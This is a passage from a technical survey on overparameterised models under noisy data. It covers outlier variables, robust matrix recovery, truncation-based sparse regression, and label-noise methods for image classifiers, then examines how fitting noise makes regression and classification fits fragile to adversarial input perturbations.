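The theorem assumes infinitesimal steps, an infinitesimal initialisation, convergence to an exact fit, and measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter. Symmetric matrices that commute share their eigenvectors, so the measurements depend only on the n diagonal entries of the unknown matrix in that shared basis. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2021) call the commutativity assumption unrealistic in *Rank Overspecified Robust Matrix Recovery*. It fails even in You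 and colleagues' main test, where each measurement is a single entry of the matrix. You and colleagues regard it as a convenience of the proof, since earlier experiments on related problems worked without it.

In that test, they corrupted 30% of the entries of a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 5. The error was lowest at α = √50, about 7. This agrees with an earlier result by Candès and others that λ = 1/√n recovers the matrix in the penalised problem under suitable conditions. The same ratio worked for a wide range of ranks and corruption levels, so the user did not need to know either.

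You and colleagues then replaced UUᵀ with an image-generating network and trained it to reproduce a single corrupted photograph, in which a random share of the pixels had turned black or white. Such networks tend to fit the image first, an effect known as the deep image prior, but eventually they fit the corruption too. With outlier variables and α = 500, the quality of the recovered image improved until it levelled off. The same training settings worked for four images and for four levels of corruption. In every case the result was closer to the original than what the same network produced without outlier variables, even though You and colleagues stopped training that network at its best point, which they could identify only by using the clean image.

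### Absolute loss without outlier variables

Eliminating s leads to the absolute loss, so a natural alternative is to minimise that loss directly. The loss has a corner at zero, so we use a subgradient, which weights each measurement only by the sign of its residual. Random outliers then mostly cancel, however large they are. But a model with enough parameters can still fit them eventually, so the result depends on the starting point, the step sizes and the stopping time.

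Ding and colleagues used steps that shrink during training. For normally distributed measurements, they proved exact recovery of a d × d matrix of rank r when U has k ≥ r columns. The outliers may take any values, even coordinated ones, if their positions are random and their share is small. The proof requires about dk³ measurements. With d = 100 and k = 100, this is 100 million, although the matrix has only 5,050 distinct entries. The guarantee therefore does not cover models with more parameters than data, but in experiments the shrinking steps prevented overfitting for such models.

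A small start removes the dependence on k. Ma and Fattahi (2022), in *Global Convergence of Sub-gradient Method for Robust Matrix Recovery*, need on the order of

κ⁴dr²/(1 − ε)²

measurements, up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the share of random outliers and κ is the ratio of the matrix's largest to smallest nonzero eigenvalue. Any share below 1 is allowed, although 90% corruption multiplies the requirement by 100. Each update multiplies U, so directions that start near zero and receive no consistent signal stay negligible for a long time. In one experiment, a run from a scale of 10⁻¹⁵ recovered the true matrix, while a run from a scale of 1 found a wrong matrix with a lower training loss. The true matrix was therefore not the global minimum.

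Ma and Fattahi (2022), in *Blessing of Nonconvexity in Deep Linear Models*, give the closest result for regression. They write θ as the entrywise product of N vectors and minimise the absolute loss, starting from small values. The inputs are standard normal, the true coefficients are sparse and non-negative, and a random fraction ε of the responses contain outliers with mean zero, while the rest contain no noise.

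With one layer, which is ordinary linear regression, the true θ may not be a local minimum when p is at least 10n, so gradient steps can lead away from it. With two or more layers, the estimate comes close to the true θ and stays there about (1 − ε)√(n/k) times as long as it took to arrive, where k is the number of nonzero coefficients. For n = 1,000, k = 10 and ε = 5%, this factor is 9.5 if the constants are 1. After that, the estimate may slowly drift towards fitting the outliers. In one case with 300 examples, 500 features and 10% corruption, the one-layer model quickly overfitted, and the three-layer model predicted best.

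The theorem requires more data than that example had. For 100,000 features and a starting value of 10⁻⁶, with all constants set to 1, it requires about 17,000 examples for one nonzero coefficient and about four million for ten equal ones. At four million, the model no longer has more parameters than examples.

### Truncation before descent

Heavy-tailed data can also be truncated before gradient descent starts, which limits the influence of extreme values. Fan, Yang and Yu (2021) do this in *Understanding Implicit Regularization in Over-Parameterized Single Index Model*, then run gradient descent without a penalty. In their model, the response is an unknown, possibly nonlinear function of xᵀθ* plus noise, so linear regression is a special case.

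For a linear model with independent standard normal inputs, the average of yᵢxᵢ estimates θ*. A few extreme values can ruin this average, so Fan and colleagues first cut every response and every input back to a threshold τ. For other input distributions, they replace xᵢ by its score, the negative gradient of the log density, which they assume to be known. Call the resulting average z. They write θ = w∘w − v∘v and repeat

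w ← w − η(θ − z)∘w

v ← v + η(θ − z)∘v,

starting from a small value a. This minimises ‖θ − z‖², so the data affect the run only through z, and the method never fits the individual responses.

If training continued forever, the estimate would approach z, which has an error in all p coefficients. But early in training, coefficient j grows roughly like exp(2η|zⱼ|t), so it takes a time proportional to log(1/a)/|zⱼ| to become noticeable. True signals have large |zⱼ| and appear first, while coefficients that contain only noise have |zⱼ| of order √(log p/n) and appear much later. Stopping between these times keeps the signals and drops most of the noise.

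The squared error in θ is then of order s₀·log(p)/n, where s₀ is the number of nonzero coefficients. This is the best possible rate up to constants, and it requires only bounded fourth moments of the responses and scores. The threshold is

τ = ½(Mn/log p)^(1/4),

where M is a bound on these fourth moments, which the user has to know or estimate. For n = 1,000, p = 2,000 and M = 12, τ is about 3.2.

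Earlier results for squared loss needed light-tailed noise. For example, Zhao, Yang and He (2019), in *Implicit Regularization via Hadamard Product Over-Parametrization in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, obtained nearly optimal sparse estimates from the same form of θ, also with early stopping. According to Fan and colleagues, that approach needs about s₀²·log p examples, while theirs needs about s₀·log p. Their method needs fewer examples because it uses the known distribution of the inputs.

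More recent work estimates each gradient robustly instead of truncating the data once. *Two-Stage Robust Sparse Gradient Methods for Regression Under Heavy-Tailed Designs* (2026) uses medians of means, which average the gradient within groups of examples and then take the median across groups. This gives nearly optimal rates, but an explicit projection, rather than implicit regularisation, keeps the estimate sparse. The paper leaves adversarial corruption to future work.

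### Image classifiers with wrong labels

Liu and colleagues applied outlier variables to image classification, giving each training image a vector s with one entry per class. The entry for the given label can only be positive, the others can only be negative, and all lie between −1 and 1. The error from a wrong label is therefore bounded, unlike an outlier in regression.

In 2022, they compared ordinary training with their method after changing a share of the training labels at random. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. Test accuracies were:

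| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, with s | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, with s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86.3% | 93.2% | 51.4% | 74.7% |
| 40% | 82.7% | 90.1% | 45.2% | 70.1% |
| 60% | 76.2% | 86.8% | 36.3% | 60.3% |
| 80% | 59.3% | 68.3% | 20.2% | 30.2% |

When 40% of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the network's own predictions matched only about 60% of the given labels at the end of training, so it had not fitted most of the wrong labels. Training took 1.0 hours instead of 0.9.

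An earlier method based on the network's early predictions did better when 80% of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, reaching 73.9% accuracy. Liu and colleagues reached 94.0% at that noise level by adding two standard regularisation techniques, which probably account for most of the improvement. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10 with real human labelling errors, this extended method reached 93.2%, compared with 77.7% for ordinary training of a different network.

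Later researchers have mostly used the method as a component of other methods. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) combined it with a method that uses information available only during training. The combination was more accurate than either method alone on every data set tested. *Coordinated Sparse Recovery of Label Noise* (2024) also builds on it and attributes its success to the early phase of training, when the network is still robust enough for its errors to help identify wrong labels.

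### How much is proved for regression?

The theorem that Liu and colleagues prove for linear models explains less than these experiments suggest. It guarantees exact recovery of both θ* and the outliers if

k²r < n/(4μ),

where k is the number of outliers, r is the rank of X, and μ ≥ 1 measures how strongly the column space of X concentrates on single examples. If one direction affects only one example, no method can tell whether an error there is signal or an outlier.

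With 1,000 examples and rank 10, the condition allows at most four outliers, even in the best case. With p > n and linearly independent inputs, the rank is n and the condition allows none. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their low-rank assumption prevents the linear model from overfitting wrong labels the way a deep network can. In the running example, where the rank is 1,000, exact recovery is impossible because θ always fits up to about 1.3 of each outlier. The method still predicts well there because the weak features dilute what θ fits.

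Corrupted inputs remain a weakness, as they are for the Huber loss. Even at the best ratio in the table, a single example whose first feature and response are both 1,000 moves that feature's estimated coefficient to about 1, when the true value is zero.

General theory is only beginning to replace such case-by-case analysis. In *Implicit Regularization of Infinitesimally-perturbed Gradient Descent Toward Low-dimensional Solutions*, Ma, Liang and Fattahi (2025) give conditions under which gradient descent with tiny random perturbations stays close to a low-dimensional set of solutions. They prove that the conditions hold for matrix recovery, but check them only by simulation for sparse regression. Their theory also requires a smooth objective, which excludes the absolute loss.

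## Does fitting noise make predictions fragile when test inputs are perturbed?

An exact fit that predicts well on ordinary test inputs can fail badly when someone alters those inputs slightly. In the running example with unit signal and noise, the minimum-norm fit has an excess risk of 0.027, which rises to 0.22 if an attacker can change each test input by about 1% of its length. The attacker does not change the training data.

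The usual measure is the adversarial risk, which is the average over new inputs x of the largest value of

((x + δ)ᵀθ̂ − xᵀθ*)²

over all changes δ of length at most α. At α = 0 it equals the excess risk.

### How an attacker exploits the weak coefficients

Most of the fitted noise in the running example sits in the 100,000 weak coefficients. Each is only about 0.01 in size, but together their squared length is about n/100 = 10. On an ordinary new input, their contributions mostly cancel and shift the prediction by only about 0.1. An attacker can choose changes to the input whose contributions all add up. The largest shift from a change of length 1 equals the length of the coefficient vector, and the weak coefficients alone allow a shift of √10 ≈ 3.2. This changes a typical weak feature by a tenth of its standard deviation. A random change of the same length would shift the prediction by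 about 0.01.

The damaging direction is a combination of training inputs. Moving the test input a distance of 1 along one training example's weak vector, which has length 10, changes the prediction by about a tenth of that example's error. Because the 1,000 weak vectors are nearly orthogonal, an attacker can move the input slightly towards every example with a positive error and away from every example with a negative one. Over a total distance of 1, these moves change the prediction by about √1,000/10, which is again 3.2.

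Expanding the square gives

adversarial risk = α²‖θ̂‖² + 2α‖θ̂‖ · E|xᵀ(θ̂ − θ*)| + excess risk.

For unit signal and noise, this gives:

| Coefficients | Squared length | Excess risk | Adversarial risk at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True coefficients | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Least squares, 10 strong features only | 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.04 |
| Gradient descent stopped at τ = 0.003 | 1.5 | 0.024 | 0.07 |
| Ridge, μ = 100 | 3.2 | 0.037 | 0.13 |
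| Exact fit | 10.9 | 0.027 | 0.22 |
| Exact fit, enlarged example with n = 10,000 | 101 | 0.002 | 1.1 |

In the enlarged example, the excess risk is less than a tenth of its earlier value, but the squared length is about nine times larger. Under attack, the fit is then worse than always predicting zero, which has a risk of 1 whatever the attacker does.

Random outliers in the training data also do more harm when test inputs are perturbed. The squared length of the weak coefficients is roughly ‖ξ‖²/100, regardless of which examples have the errors. Shifting 5% of the responses by 10 at random raises it to about 60. The ordinary excess risk is still only 0.12, but the adversarial risk at α = 0.1 is about 1.2.

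### When is the minimum-norm fit vulnerable?

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that this happens throughout the benign setting if there is enough noise. They make the same assumptions about the inputs as Bartlett and colleagues, and average over random signs of the true coefficients. Let T be the total variance of the weak directions. The average squared length of the fit is then at least a constant times

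nσ²/T.

If overfitting is benign and σ² is much larger than T/n, then as n grows, the excess risk tends to zero but the adversarial risk tends to infinity for every fixed α > 0. The true function's adversarial risk stays bounded because its coefficients have a bounded length.

The noise condition is easy to meet. If the strong directions have variance 1, the weak features shrink the coefficients on those directions by a fraction of about T/n. Benign overfitting requires this fraction to go to zero, so any constant noise level eventually becomes much larger than T/n. The same ratio controls both effects, so halving T in the running example would roughly halve the shrinkage of the signal but double the squared length of the fitted noise.

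Without noise, the fit is a projection of θ* and cannot be longer than θ*, so the adversarial risk stays bounded. Hao and Zhang also proved a version of their result for very wide two-layer networks whose weights stay close to their starting values.

### Do ridge penalties and adversarial training help?

A ridge penalty shortens the coefficient vector but also shrinks the signal. Hao and Zhang showed that under further conditions, every penalty μ > 0 satisfies

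(excess risk at μ)/(‖θ*‖² · excess risk at 0) + (adversarial risk at μ)/α² → ∞.

For true coefficients of fixed length, either the adversarial risk diverges or the excess risk becomes many times larger than that of the exact fit. The further conditions are that the variances and the true coefficients do not fall too quickly along the principal directions, and that the noise does not overwhelm the signal.

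This trade-off concerns rates, so a ridge fit's excess risk may still tend to zero. The trade-off disappears when a few directions carry all the signal, as in the running example. With n = 10,000, a penalty of 1,000 cuts the squared length from 101 to 1.7 and raises the excess risk only from 0.002 to 0.011. If the penalty grows like √n, the excess risk still tends to zero and the length stays bounded.

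Adversarial training is a more direct defence. It minimises the training error after an imagined attacker has perturbed each training input by up to δ. For linear regression with Euclidean perturbations, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, write this objective as

(1/n) · Σᵢ (|yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ| + δ‖θ‖)².

When p > n and the inputs are linearly independent, they proved that the minimum-norm interpolator minimises this objective for every δ up to a threshold. In the Euclidean case, the threshold is

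‖θ̂‖ / (n · maxᵢ |aᵢ|), with a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

In the running example, ‖θ̂‖ is 3.3 and the largest |aᵢ| is typically about 0.034, so the threshold is just under 0.1. Training against perturbations of length 0.09 therefore returns exactly the same fragile fit, although early stopping would cut the adversarial risk at that radius by about two thirds. This happens because expanding the square gives a term proportional to δ‖θ‖ times the absolute residual, and when δ is small, even a slight misfit raises the loss through this term by more than a shorter coefficient vector lowers it.

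The largest shift in the prediction also depends on how the attacker is limited. If the attacker may change every feature by up to e, the largest shift is e times the coefficients' ℓ1 norm of about 800. Changing each feature by up to 0.001, or 3% of a weak feature's standard deviation, can therefore move the prediction by 0.8. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that under such attacks, adding features can make the minimum Euclidean norm fit less robust.

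### Interpolation can hurt without noise

The adversarial risk diverges in this way only when the data are noisy. But even without noise, an exact fit can be less robust than a penalised one. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, for normal inputs of equal variance with p/n fixed. They allow only perturbations perpendicular to θ*, which leave the true response unchanged.

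The minimum-norm fit has one part along θ* and one perpendicular to it. With four features per example, the fit recovers a quarter of θ*, and if θ* has unit length, the perpendicular part has squared length 0.19. The attack affects only this perpendicular part. A ridge penalty shrinks that part faster than it increases the error along θ*, so some positive penalty gives the lowest risk under attack.

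The gain is modest in this case. For perturbations of length 0.4, Donhauser and colleagues' formula gives a risk of 1.02 for the exact fit and 0.96 for the best ridge fit, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The same penalty raises the ordinary excess risk from 0.75 to about 0.82. They also removed almost all noise from a dataset of handwritten 1s and 3s, and found that early stopping improved the robust accuracy of a small network trained to distinguish the two digits.

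### How closely can a model fit the noise?

These results concern particular fits, so a different interpolator might be safer. In January 2026, Peng and Yang ruled this out for one large class of problems. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, studied estimation of an unknown smooth function of d inputs, where d is fixed and the training inputs fill a cube. Let β measure the smoothness of the function, and let the attacker move a new input by up to r. The best worst-case risk that any estimator can achieve is of order

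r^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

Now require the estimator to come within t of every training response. This adds a cost equal to the average over new inputs of

E maxᵢ (|ξᵢ| − t)₊²,

where the maximum covers the training examples within the attacker's reach and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. The attacker simply moves the new input to the training example with the largest error.

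If the tolerance t is at least a suitable constant times √(log n), the added risk doesn't change the rate. However, the largest of n normal errors is about σ√(2·log n), so a model with this tolerance hardly has to fit the noise. If t grows more slowly than √(log n) by a power of log n, and r is at least of order n^(−1/d), the risk falls more slowly than any power of n. For exact fits, and for any t below a constant times σ, the added risk is of order nr^d when the attacker can rarely reach a training example, and the risk no longer vanishes once r is of order n^(−1/d).

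At a fixed perturbation radius r, more data makes exact fits less robust, because the attacker can reach more training examples and choose the one with the largest error. The square of that error averages about 8σ² when 100 examples are within reach and 16σ² when 10,000 are. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size.

Their simulations show the effect even with a modest sample. They used a cubic function with 80 training examples and noise of variance 0.5. On unperturbed inputs, an ordinary smoothing method had a median error of 0.072, and an exact fit that theory predicts is optimal on such inputs had an error of 0.093. When the attacker could move inputs by 0.05 on an interval of length 4, the smoothing method's error rose to 0.158 and the exact fit's rose to 0.827.

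For very wide neural networks, early stopping avoids this loss of robustness. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, proved that stopping training at the right time achieves the best possible rate for adversarial risk over a related class of smooth functions. The adversarial risk of the minimum-norm exact fit diverges. It also diverges for a kernel with narrow spikes that other researchers had designed to overfit benignly in fixed dimensions.

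### Wrong labels in classification

In classification, an attacker can exploit a mislabelled training example in the same way. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, considered data that lie mostly in a limited number of small balls, each containing only one class. With enough examples, every ball contains at least one mislabelled example. A classifier that fits all the labels is wrong at that example, so an attacker can fool it on any input in the ball by moving the input there. For 100 equally likely balls and 1% wrong labels, about 76,000 examples are enough to put a wrong label in every ball with 95% probability. The classifier's error on unperturbed inputs may still be low.

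Sanyal and colleagues also found that networks trained on standard image sets to resist adversarial attacks failed to fit some mislabelled training images and some correctly labelled but unusual ones.

Real images may not form such balls. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed that assumption. Take any bounded region that contains a share m of the inputs, and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. If n is at least

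(8N/(mη)) · log(2N/δ),

where η is the share of wrong labels, then with probability 1 − δ every interpolating classifier has an adversarial error of at least m/4 for perturbations of length ρ.

The number N of examples the theorem requires usually grows exponentially with the dimension d. For small images of handwritten digits, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that it could exceed 10⁷⁸⁴, whereas experiments show this fragility with 50,000. No general theorem can close this gap, because they also constructed classifiers on a high-dimensional sphere that fit 1.01^d noisy labels and still resist attack. These classifiers confine each error to a tiny neighbourhood of its training example.

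A linear model cannot confine its errors like this. In the running example, a new input is typically about 15 away from each training input, so a perturbation of length 1 is too short to reach one. The fit is still fragile, because a small move of the input towards many training examples at once changes the prediction.

Robustness also depends on the kind of label noise. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators, who had got about 9% wrong. These networks were almost as robust as those trained on clean labels, but random errors at the same rate reduced robustness more. Human annotators tend to mislabel unusual images, so fewer test images lie near the mislabelled ones.

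### Robust classifiers that still fit the noise

Fitting wrong labels does not always make a classifier fragile. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) studied two classes centred at μ and −μ, with independent subgaussian variation in each of d features. They proved that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit all the training labels, including a small constant share of wrong ones, and still come close to the lowest possible error on adversarially perturbed test inputs.

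The theorem requires d to be at least of order n², up to a logarithmic factor, and at least of order n‖μ‖². The perturbation must be bounded and smaller than the margin between the training classes. For Euclidean perturbations, the error under attack approaches the share of wrong labels if ‖μ‖ grows like d^r with ¼ < r ≤ ½. In simulations with 50 training examples and 10% wrong labels, this error fell towards 10% as d increased when r was 0.3 or 0.4, but eventually rose when r was 0.2.

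This is compatible with the divergence in regression, because a classifier errs only when the attack changes the sign of its score. If the coefficients have length 1, a typical score is of order ‖μ‖²/√d, which grows with d when r exceeds ¼. A perturbation of length ε can change the score by at most ε. In the regression setting, the signal stays fixed as the fitted noise grows, and every shift in the prediction counts as error.

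The result also doesn't show that interpolation is the best choice. Donhauser and colleagues found that, with p/n fixed and no wrong labels, adversarially trained logistic regression was more robust to attacks with a ridge penalty or early stopping than when it fitted every label.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, extended the positive result to a simplified transformer for images. If the signal is strong enough and the perturbation is small relative to it, adversarial training drives both training and test error under attack close to zero. Their data contain random variation in the inputs but no wrong labels, so the theorem does not cover the label noise that Sanyal and colleagues identified as a cause of fragility.
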